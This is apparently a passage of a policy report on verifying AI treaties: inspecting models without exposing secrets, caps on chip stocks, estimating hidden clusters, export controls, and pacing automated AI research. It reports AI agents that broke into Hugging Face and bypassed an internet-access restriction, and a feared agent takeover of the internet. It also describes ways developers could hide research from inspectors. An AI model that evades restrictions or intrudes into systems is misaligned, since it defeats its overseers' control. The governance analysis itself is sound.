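| Encryption tied to one device | Which device can run the weights | Speculative |
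| Two-key encryption | That nobody used the finished model before its tests | Existing chips offer one possible basis, with the same weakness |
| Model registry | Which models a developer admits to having | Possible with an ordinary database, but no proof that it is complete |
| Puzzle for loaded models | What the declared chips are running | An outline, with no suitable puzzle yet |
| Protection against top state attackers | That outsiders probably can't steal the weights | No civilian AI data centre thought to have it, and years of work needed |

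Scher and Thiergart reached a similar judgment in 2024. They expected most verification methods to need years of research and listed protecting weights from theft among the tasks governments should start early.

### Inspecting secrets without revealing them

The main objection to these inspections is that they could expose the secrets they should protect. An inspector who can read a model's weights could copy the whole product, whereas one who examines a missile can't leave with it. Records of internal use may contain research ideas and classified work. Attackers could also exploit any new channel created for verifiers.

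States have rejected inspections for such reasons before. Harack and colleagues write that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would reveal how his regime protected itself. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because effective checks could expose the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology companies.

Supporters of verification reply that inspectors don't need to see the weights. Both sides could build a neutral data centre in a third country, inspect its equipment together and allow nothing in or out unless they both agreed. The developer would send its encrypted model, the verifier would send its tests, and the computer would output only whether the model passed. A 1-terabyte model contains 8 × 10¹² bits, and a thousand yes-or-no verdicts reveal at most a thousand, so nobody could steal the model from the verdicts.

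Where software can't decide, Harack and colleagues would let a human assessor look at selected material inside the building and send out a single yes or no. One low-tech way to send the answer is a flag that both sides can watch from outside. Because assessors would remember what they saw, they might have to accept a ban of several years on working for governments or leading AI companies.

The reply is convincing on weight theft, but a single bit of information can still be valuable. A verifier might choose a test that shows whether a rival's model can break into a particular military system. The developer could prevent this by reading every test in advance, but it could then train the model to pass. Harack and colleagues want both sides to know how the testing system works while keeping some of the test content secret. The developer would then have to rely on other checks to confirm that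 the hidden questions are legitimate.

Measuring a chip's power use a thousand times a second can also leak data, even when the chip uses confidential computing. Averages over longer periods avoid this danger and may be enough to show that the declared work accounts for the electricity used.

The harder problem is building a computer that two rivals trust. Harack and colleagues know of no way to check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. They propose enclosing such chips in simpler hardware that both sides can inspect. As of 2025, however, no one had published a robust solution to the security problems of a neutral data centre. Baker and colleagues list small, jointly secured clusters among the things states still have to build. A neutral site that held several countries' best models would also be an extremely attractive target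 for spies.

An agreement could therefore begin with records of internal use and leave tests on the weights for later. In the July investigation, Wijk and colleagues used such records to establish the scale of the attack, drawing on transcripts and messages. They spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They didn't check OpenAI's own account of the incident.

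A rival government wouldn't trust a report on those terms, and OpenAI wouldn't send a rival its unredacted transcripts. A jointly trusted computer could check narrower facts, such as whether the monitor processed every transcript and whether staff paused the agents after a severe alert. These checks mostly compare lists and times, so they could run on older, simpler chips that both sides can inspect. Testing a trillion-parameter model, however, needs advanced chips that nobody can fully check.

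## Limiting a race by capping the stock of AI chips

An agreement that limits how many AI chips each side owns avoids most of the difficulty of inspecting secrets, because inspectors don't need to see a model, its training data or the records of its use. Under such a rule, which Baker and colleagues call a compute cap, the total computing power of the clusters a party owns may not exceed a set limit, whatever the party uses them for.

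To check compliance, the verifier asks each party to declare its chips and then completes only subgoal 2B, making sure that nobody has a large undeclared cluster. A cap doesn't depend on the other three subgoals, which concern what the chips are doing and what the resulting models are like. A state would therefore be complying if it trained a dangerous model with chips below its cap, but not if it owned too many chips, even if it kept them switched off.

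*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes declarations in which states could tell an international organisation where each advanced AI chip was, what it could do, and where the machines that make such chips were. States would also ensure that every chip had a unique identifier. Chips good enough for data centres would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage or disposal sites, or briefly in transit. An inspector who found a pallet of them anywhere else would have evidence of a violation without knowing how they had been used. Inspectors would also have to count the chips at declared sites, since one with 10,000 declared chips might hold 15,000.

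A cap on the number of chips a country's companies own doesn't limit how many they can rent. Under current US export rules, Chinese companies can generally rent chips in data centres outside China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an analysis of chip smuggling. Suppose a Chinese company rents a data centre in Malaysia from an American company. A treaty that counts chips by owner would count these towards the American cap, while one that counts by location would assign them to Malaysia, which may not have a cap. The parties could instead count rented chips towards the customer's cap, but cloud companies would then have to tell inspectors who their customers were, which is a little of the checking that the cap was supposed to avoid.

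### Why the total matters in a race

A state's stock of AI chips limits how many models it can train and how many copies it can run. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. If each copy of a trillion-parameter model needs 13 H100s, a million H100s could hold about 77,000 copies.

A large stock of chips also lets a state change course quickly. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's computing power served its customers, and OpenAI could have switched those chips to training without buying more. A rival government that plans for the worst case has to consider what chips could do next month as well as what they are doing now, so it will worry about commercial and even idle chips. A promise to use them peacefully will reassure it only if switching them to another use would take long enough for it to notice.

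A "compute cap" can also limit the computation used to develop a single AI system, rather than the stock of chips. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafts a ban on AI systems whose development takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP, with compulsory regulation above 10²¹. States would report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware only so that others could check that nobody was using it to build a banned system, and they could own any number of chips. At the working speed of 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for each H100, an owner of 4 million could lawfully complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP about every four minutes, or some 345 a day.

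Miotti's draft addresses the race itself only with a promise to negotiate in good faith about ending it. The ban would still remove much of the reward for winning, since the parties also couldn't possess or use a system above the threshold. But each side could keep building up chips, and would have to trust its inspections of the other's training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list two later proposals that also limit computing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at the working speed. Those limits come closer to a cap on hardware, but if they apply to each cluster separately, a state could still build any number of clusters.

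### What a hidden cluster would change

Here is an illustrative example with invented stocks. State A declares 4 million H100-equivalents and state B declares 2 million, as their agreement allows. B secretly keeps another 100,000. A's real lead is then 4 million to 2.1 million, a ratio of 1.9 instead of 2.0. At the working speed, the hidden chips perform 10²⁰ operations a second, so they could complete a very large training run in:

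10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

| H100-equivalents that B hides | Ratio of A's stock to B's | Time for the hidden chips to perform 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.99 | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 1.90 | 12 days |
| 660,000 | 1.50 | 42 hours |
| 1,600,000 | 1.11 | 17 hours |

If the agreement is meant to calm a race, A can tolerate 100,000 hidden chips. With them, B can't train many more models or run many more copies than A expected, and A would probably make the same plans if it knew about them.

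The same 100,000 chips could defeat an agreement meant to prevent loss of control, because one forbidden training run may be enough to cause it. Scher and colleagues therefore focus on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Their draft covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, however many chips the state has declared. B's hidden cluster is 6,250 times that size and would reach their ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. If both states doubled their declared stocks, the hidden chips would distort the ratio only half as much, but they could train a forbidden model just as fast.

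Tolerance for hidden chips in a race has limits. If A believes a single training run could give B a decisive advantage, the absolute number of hidden chips also matters to A. Finding even a small hidden cluster would also make A wonder what else B was hiding, and A might respond to that suspicion rather than to the 100,000 chips.

Some tolerance for hidden chips is still very useful, because a cap relies on searching for them, the task that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to fail first. They consider a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents hard, though not impossible, to hide. To lower the ratio to 1.5, B would need to hide nearly seven sites of that size, or about 670 sites of 1,000 each. The smaller sites would be harder to find and poorly suited to one large training run, but B could use them to run many copies of a model.

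B could also get around a cap on specialised AI chips by buying consumer hardware. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s, so B would need about 300,000 cards to add 100,000 H100-equivalents. Somebody would probably notice a purchase of that size, unless B spread it over many buyers and several years.

### How well outsiders can estimate a stock

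Researchers already estimate stocks without declarations, mostly from sales. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates how many chips exist from chipmakers' revenue and typical prices, then divides the chips among owners. Nvidia, for example, has repeatedly reported that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and checks the result against how much some of these companies spend on equipment and buildings.

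Electricity capacity can be used as a separate check on chip counts. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or about 1,470 watts for each H100-generation chip and the equipment around it. By the end of 2025, CoreWeave had 850 megawatts. Epoch AI estimated which newer chips the company had installed and arrived at 781,000 H100-equivalents. A cruder method, multiplying the 850 megawatts by the computing power per megawatt at OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, gives 734,000, about 6% less.

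This calculation depends heavily on the type of chip. An inspector who assumed that all 850 megawatts powered H100s would have arrived at about 577,000, roughly a quarter too low. Power readings therefore work best when the inspector also knows which chips the owner bought.

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 vary a lot in precision:

| Stock | Best estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
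| CoreWeave, chips in operation | 781,000 | 758,000–805,000 |
| SpaceXAI, chips it uses | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
| Google, its own TPU chips | Almost 4 million | 3.1–4.5 million |
| OpenAI, chips it uses | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind, chips it uses | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Chips smuggled into China, 2024–2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The range for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. This uncertainty wouldn't matter for a national cap, which would count all of Google's chips.

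The ranges also leave out some mistakes. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April correction that removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, around 5% of the estimated world total, because researchers had in effect counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice. The error was ten times the size of the hidden cluster in the example. Timing adds further uncertainty, since Nvidia records a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and the chips may not be running in a data centre until months later.

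AI chips are also harder to find than to count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified sites holding only 15% of the world's AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. A verifier would need to locate far more of the chips before it could rule out a hidden cluster.

### China's stock is the hardest to estimate

Three published figures for China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5% to 15%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives China 15% of the total performance in its dataset and the United States about 75%. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page updated in November 2026, reports a newer estimate, based on customs records and domestic production, that about 10% of the computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Epoch AI's ownership figures, which exclude smuggled chips, give Chinese companies just over 5% at the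 end of 2025. The figures cover different periods and count different things, so each side in a negotiation could pick the one that suited it.

Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty, and Epoch AI estimated it in two ways. It first used indictments and news reports, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. It adjusted for false allegations, assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, and arrived at roughly 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each seems to sell, and got about 700,000. Its combined estimate of 660,000 would be around a third of all the AI computing power in China.

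One case in the data involved a check like the one treaty inspectors would make, comparing import records with the chips on site. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The comparison doesn't show where the other roughly 50,000 chips went, and Epoch AI allows that none may have reached China.

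The evidence from sellers is weaker. CNAS (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Estimating from demand doesn't narrow the range much. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the number of chips needed to supply the AI computing that people in China use. The result depends heavily on the share of chips operating at any moment, which ChinaTalk puts at 10% to 30%. Changing that share by one percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents, more than the hidden cluster in the example.

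These errors matter less for a race than they seem to, because they don't change which side is ahead. The five largest American cloud and internet companies own about 14 million H100-equivalents. China had acquired roughly 1.2 million legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. With the lowest estimate of smuggling, those five companies had about nine times as much computing power as China, and with the highest, five times as much. But nobody could use estimates this uncertain to enforce a cap that depended on a ratio of exactly seven.

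A treaty would improve the figures, since inspectors could visit sites and read serial numbers. Its parties would also have to persuade the owners of smuggled chips to declare them. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so owners there might come forward if the United States promised not to use the declarations to prosecute their suppliers. Without that promise, the chips that are already hardest to trace would probably go uncounted.

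### Differences in algorithms and chips

Two states with the same number of chips can get very different results from them. If better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a two-to-one lead in chips is worth:

log 2 ÷ log 3 ≈ 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months

B could therefore match A with half the chips if its methods were about eight months ahead. If the computation needed fell sixfold a year, a lead of less than five months would be enough. A cap might even encourage both sides to compete on algorithms, where a verifier can observe very little.

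A cap would slow that competition somewhat, because researchers need chips to find better methods. Epoch AI estimates that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, a state would have to choose between running more experiments, training larger models and running more copies for its customers.

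Another problem is that the unit of measurement, H100-equivalents, reflects only a chip's peak 8-bit speed. How well a chip runs a model also depends on its memory and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

Recent chips have improved faster in those respects than in peak speed. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. On average, each H100-equivalent therefore became almost 1.8 times as useful for running agents. By replacing its hardware, a state could stay at its cap and still run far more agents than its rival had agreed to.

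Chipmakers could also design chips that the unit undercounts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* rates chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers, or with 16-bit numbers if they don't support 8-bit. An H100 is about half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so an otherwise identical chip without 8-bit support would count as about half an H100 but train a 16-bit model just as quickly. This convention is harmless in research, but a treaty would need a stricter one. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts a cluster if either its computing power or its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, and a cap could similarly use whichever measure gives the higher figure.

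Peak speed can also overstate a stock. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, but Epoch AI cautions that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not reflect their real performance. China could reasonably object to a cap that counted those chips at full rated speed if software problems kept them running well below it.

### Civilian demand and the problem of a fair ratio

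A cap that applies to AI chips regardless of their use restricts harmless uses along with dangerous ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to users other than the five leading developers. The best estimates for those five add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 30% of the total. Companies use other chips to recommend videos, select advertisements, add AI features to search engines or serve cloud customers.

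The economic cost of a cap would grow every year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips worth 2 million H100-equivalents. If an agreement had frozen stocks at the end of 2025, those chips would have used up a tenth of the world's allowance. Companies would have had to scrap old chips to make room for them, and services with growing user numbers would have become slower or more expensive.

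Negotiators could try to exempt civilian chips. Scher and Thiergart note that some chips are especially efficient at inference, and that manufacturers or software updates might make them useless for training, though this needs more research. A cap with this exemption would still help prevent loss of control through new training runs, but it would miss much of what worries governments in a race, since the exempt chips could run military planning tools or agents that do AI research. Exempting chips based on their owners' stated use would be worse, because inspectors would still have to verify that use. A cap high enough to allow ordinary growth seems more practical, even if it restrained the race less.

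The most difficult question is how many chips each side may have. Suppose the world total were 20 million H100-equivalents, with 72% in the United States and 10% in China. A cap of 4 million each would require the United States to give up more than 10 million and would let China double its stock. A freeze would keep the present ratio of about seven to one, so China would be agreeing to stay behind. The two sides would also dispute how many chips each has now, because counting by owner instead of location makes the American lead about fourteen to one, excluding smuggled chips.

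Each side could also exaggerate its stock before the agreement started, since a larger stock might justify a larger cap. A limit on how many chips each side adds every year might be easier to negotiate, because it wouldn't require anyone to destroy chips and new sales are better documented than existing stocks. The parties would still have to agree on how quickly, if at all, China could catch up.

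Allies make the calculation harder. An American government might insist on a separate cap for Britain or Japan, while China would want to add their chips to the American total. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power and operate in many countries, so China could argue that their chips should count towards the American cap wherever the data centres are.

### Keeping a lead through export controls

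The United States can try to stay ahead without an agreement by limiting China's access to chips and the machines that make them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for continuing to do so. Controls on manufacturing equipment have kept SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, at an older generation of technology. Even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and 4 million in 2027, which the Council considers very aggressive assumptions, the total computing power of its chips would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%.

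Later evidence is consistent with this. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

This approach has large practical advantages. The United States doesn't need China's consent, the two countries don't have to agree on a ratio, and American companies don't have to admit Chinese inspectors. A secure lead might also let American developers spend more time on safety, because they could slow down without falling behind. If the United States expects its lead to last, it has little reason to trade that lead for a cap it couldn't verify precisely.

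However, the lead depends on American policy as well as on Chinese industry. A rule from January 2026 allows case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than 2 million of them by then, about as much computing power as OpenAI uses. Filling those orders would roughly double China's stock, adding far more than all the smuggling that Epoch AI estimates. The Institute adds that if the supply of high-bandwidth memory can't grow, making an H200 for China means forgoing 1.7 times as much computing power in Nvidia's better B200 chips.

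Export controls also don't ease the pressure to race. They slow one side and leave the other free to build at full speed, so the side that is behind has a strong reason to smuggle chips, rent them abroad and develop its own. The controls don't provide for inspections, so the United States learns about China's stock mainly from indictments, market listings and intelligence. These shortcomings may be acceptable if the aim is to keep China behind. But controls can stop both governments from sacrificing safety for speed only as long as the leader uses its advantage to slow down, which nothing obliges it to do.

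A cap and export controls could work together. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers use its chips, it could replace some broad bans and let American companies sell more. A cap would allow a simpler exchange, in which China could buy chips up to an agreed total once it had declared all the chips it owned. But Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to design shared export controls that still worked if a member later broke the agreement, and China would keep any chips it had already received. The United States would therefore probably want to release chips in stages, as inspectors confirmed each part of the declaration.

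## Pacing automated AI research

A cap on chips leaves owners free to choose how to use them. In 2026, people at the leading AI companies grew particularly worried about one use, having AI develop new AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this could lead to *recursive self-improvement*, in which a system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it hadn't reached that point and might never do so, but that recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

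Proposals to slow automated AI research are called *pacing*, and they respond to two dangers. If models improve faster than developers can test them, a developer may lose control of one. Pacing also has to deal with a race, because a company that slows down alone expects its rivals to overtake it.

### The letter, the essays and the pauses

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but didn't call for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter soon had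 1,224 signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to the blogger thezvi (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped with the wording (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the letter and went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

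1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. These *embedded evaluators* check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this would need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competitors aren't normally allowed to agree to hold back a product.
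3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two of alignment research with present models could greatly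 reduce the risk. Noahpinion, an economics blog, adds that a slowdown could buy time for precautions outside AI, such as better security around biology laboratories.

Altman agreed and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia head Jensen Huang disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Elon Musk endorsed it but thought that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding them would help prevent misuse, but a developer could still use an unreleased model for research.

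Both companies had already stopped some work by then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on models it meant to deploy. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside tests of hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

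In late September, after an agent got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Including inference matters for pacing because a company that stops only its training can leave thousands of agents working on the next model.

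### A waiting period of 14 days

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build AI safely.

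Critics who want more restraint find the last of these reasons the weakest. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports much of the proposed law but sees no explanation for why Amodei believes this reason, or why Anthropic would notice in time if it were false. He would also like Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company took part. This is a fair request, because the argument about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves them out.

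Anthropic also adopted a small speed limit of its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at improving future models (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). It moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, and may delay the run further if it isn't satisfied with its safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

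The waiting period costs Anthropic less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If research goes *g* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, then the loss, in days of work at the new speed, is:

14 × (1 − 1/*g*)

The rule would set the company back about 1.3 days if a new model made research 10% faster than its predecessor did. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, or roughly one every six weeks, so the rule would slow it by about 3%. If a new model doubled the speed of research, the loss would be 7 days, or 17% of the six weeks. The rule therefore has little effect at present, but the effect grows as the improvements between models get larger. It would also limit the company to 26 generations a year if each model had to help build the next. Amodei said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits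 Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Whether this is urgent depends on how much of the research AI already does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Work counted if it reached AL4, Anthropic's name for the level of automation at which Claude leads under human supervision.

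Anthropic acknowledges that its own models rated the work. A verifier would want people to rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's rating. The figure also measures a share of work, which is weak evidence of how much that work contributes to better models, because Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks without leading any of the important ones.

A better test is whether the models themselves improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of automated research at any AI company so far. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers anything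 from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it is very unsure of that share.

Taken literally, these estimates mean that the pace would have risen from 1 to about 1.2 without AI, and that AI raised it to 2, which would be a speedup of about 1.7 times. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive. METR gave the polls very little weight because people answered them quickly and because making a researcher faster doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

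None of this establishes that the acceleration will sustain itself. Suppose that a new generation of models takes six months to develop. If AI makes that work twice as fast and the gain stops there, a new generation arrives every three months. But if every generation makes the next one a quarter quicker to develop, the times add up to:

6 + 4.5 + 3.4 + 2.5 + … = 24 months

In theory, infinitely many generations of models could fit into two years. In practice, the time needed to run experiments and build data centres would end the series early, but perhaps not before the models had become very capable. A single year of faster progress is consistent with both patterns.

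METR's evidence is closer to the first pattern. Researchers at Anthropic mostly use AI as an assistant, and METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. The estimate may also be too high, because Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

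KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that staff described "signs of life" for autonomous contributions. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, which goes well beyond the data. Still, a doubling was more than many had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

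### Why the chip count and the largest run don't show it

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, so inspectors who watched only the size of training runs would have missed it. Inspectors who tested only public models would have underestimated it, since the estimated speed-up rose from 1.7 times to 1.9 times when METR added unreleased models.

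Unlike agreements with other aims, a pacing agreement needs to verify how much computing power goes to AI research rather than to serving customers. Research computing includes experiments, training, and running the AI agents that write code, plan experiments and study the results.

Suppose a company has 1 million H100-equivalents, half for customers and half for research. Its largest training run uses 100,000 of them for 100 days. The next year, it repeats a run of the same size but moves 100,000 chips from serving customers to running research agents. An inspector who only counted chips and measured the largest run would miss this change, because the company still has 1 million chips and its largest run still uses 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

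Yet the change could be enormous. At the working speed of 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for each chip, and 2 × 10¹² operations for each unit of text from a trillion-parameter model, the 100,000 chips could produce:

10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 50 million units of text a second

If each agent produces 50 units a second, that is enough for a million agents. Inference usually uses less of a chip's capacity than training does, but even at a tenth of this efficiency the company would gain 100,000 agents. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies together have about 5,000 technical staff. An agent isn't equivalent to a researcher, and many agents would duplicate each other's work or wait for experiments to finish.

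Computing power for research is still only a proxy for progress. One good idea can produce more progress than a month of experiments, and a company can use its research chips to make models safer. Amodei wants pacing to give alignment research more time, so a cap on all research computing would partly defeat that purpose. But if the cap exempted safety research, developers would have an incentive to label their other research as safety work.

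### Telling research agents from customers

The first obstacle is that research agents and customer service are both inference, so they are harder to tell apart than training and inference are. A coding agent at a bank and one at Anthropic may run the same model on the same kind of chip, and both read files, write programs and test them. They differ in what the programs are for, and technical checks vary in how much they reveal about that.

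**Classification by cloud providers.** OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so the companies that own the data centres could classify the two developers' jobs without reading them. A provider can see how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data the chips exchange. Thousands of chips that exchange data constantly for weeks are probably training a model. Small groups of chips whose activity rises and falls with the working day are probably serving users. Research agents also run on small groups of chips, and they may work steadily through the night, but so do many customers' agents. Google is both a developer and a cloud provider, so it would have to classify its own jobs.

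**Fixed sets**, small groups of chips with slow links between them, have been proposed for enforcing a ceiling on training. They hardly hinder research agents, because 13 H100s can hold a trillion-parameter model. They also leave room for many experiments. A group of 128 H100s can complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about 22 hours, so 100,000 chips in such groups could finish some 780 runs of that size a day. Fixed sets enforce a rule about large runs well, but they could leave a developer very well equipped for automated research.

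Network taps, which record a cluster's traffic, are more useful for this purpose than fixed sets because they show where output goes. Answers to customers leave the company, while a research agent's output goes to its code stores and to the clusters that run experiments. Encrypted traffic still reveals its destination. A developer could hide research by sending it through an outside firm that poses as a customer, so inspectors would need to know who the large customers are.

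**Power sensors.** The electricity a chip draws changes with its work, and training often produces a regular rhythm in power use as many chips calculate and exchange results in step. But Harack and colleagues found in 2025 that even detailed power data don't yet reliably reveal the workload. The method seems even less promising for telling apart two jobs that run the same model.

Inspectors could re-run a random sample of a developer's work, as they would for a hosted service, to check that the developer's records are genuine. A person or an automated system would still have to read the records and decide whether the work is research.

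That last decision introduces more error than the sampling does. Suppose research takes up 20% of a company's inference. A random sample of 1,600 records would estimate this share to within about 2 percentage points. Now suppose that the classifier misses a tenth of the research and mistakes a tenth of the customers' work for research:

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%

The measured share is 6 points too high, and a larger sample wouldn't correct it. Inspectors could adjust for known error rates, but those rates would soon be out of date, because a developer that wanted to cheat would make its research look as much like a customer's work as possible.

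Physically separating customer use from research would be easier than telling them apart afterwards. A developer could declare some clusters for customers and others for research. Network taps would confirm that the customer clusters exchange data only with customers and have no connection to code stores or experiments. Inspectors could then limit research by counting the chips in the research clusters, which is much closer to what they can already do. The developer could no longer give idle customer chips to its researchers at night, and inspectors would still have to look for researchers who log in as customers. This would also need hardware that both sides trust, which doesn't exist yet.

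Anthropic's 14-day rule doesn't require measuring shares, because a verifier only has to establish that the newest model did *no* research to improve its successors during the waiting period. Traffic records could show when training ended, and re-runs could show which model answered the researchers' requests. But the company will presumably want to test the new model for safety during those 14 days, and many safety tests are research tasks. The verifier would therefore need to know what the company did with the results.

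### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator could read a research plan and ask the person who wrote it whether 10,000 agents are repairing a website or designing a training method. Amodei compares the role to that of the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and says evaluators can check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

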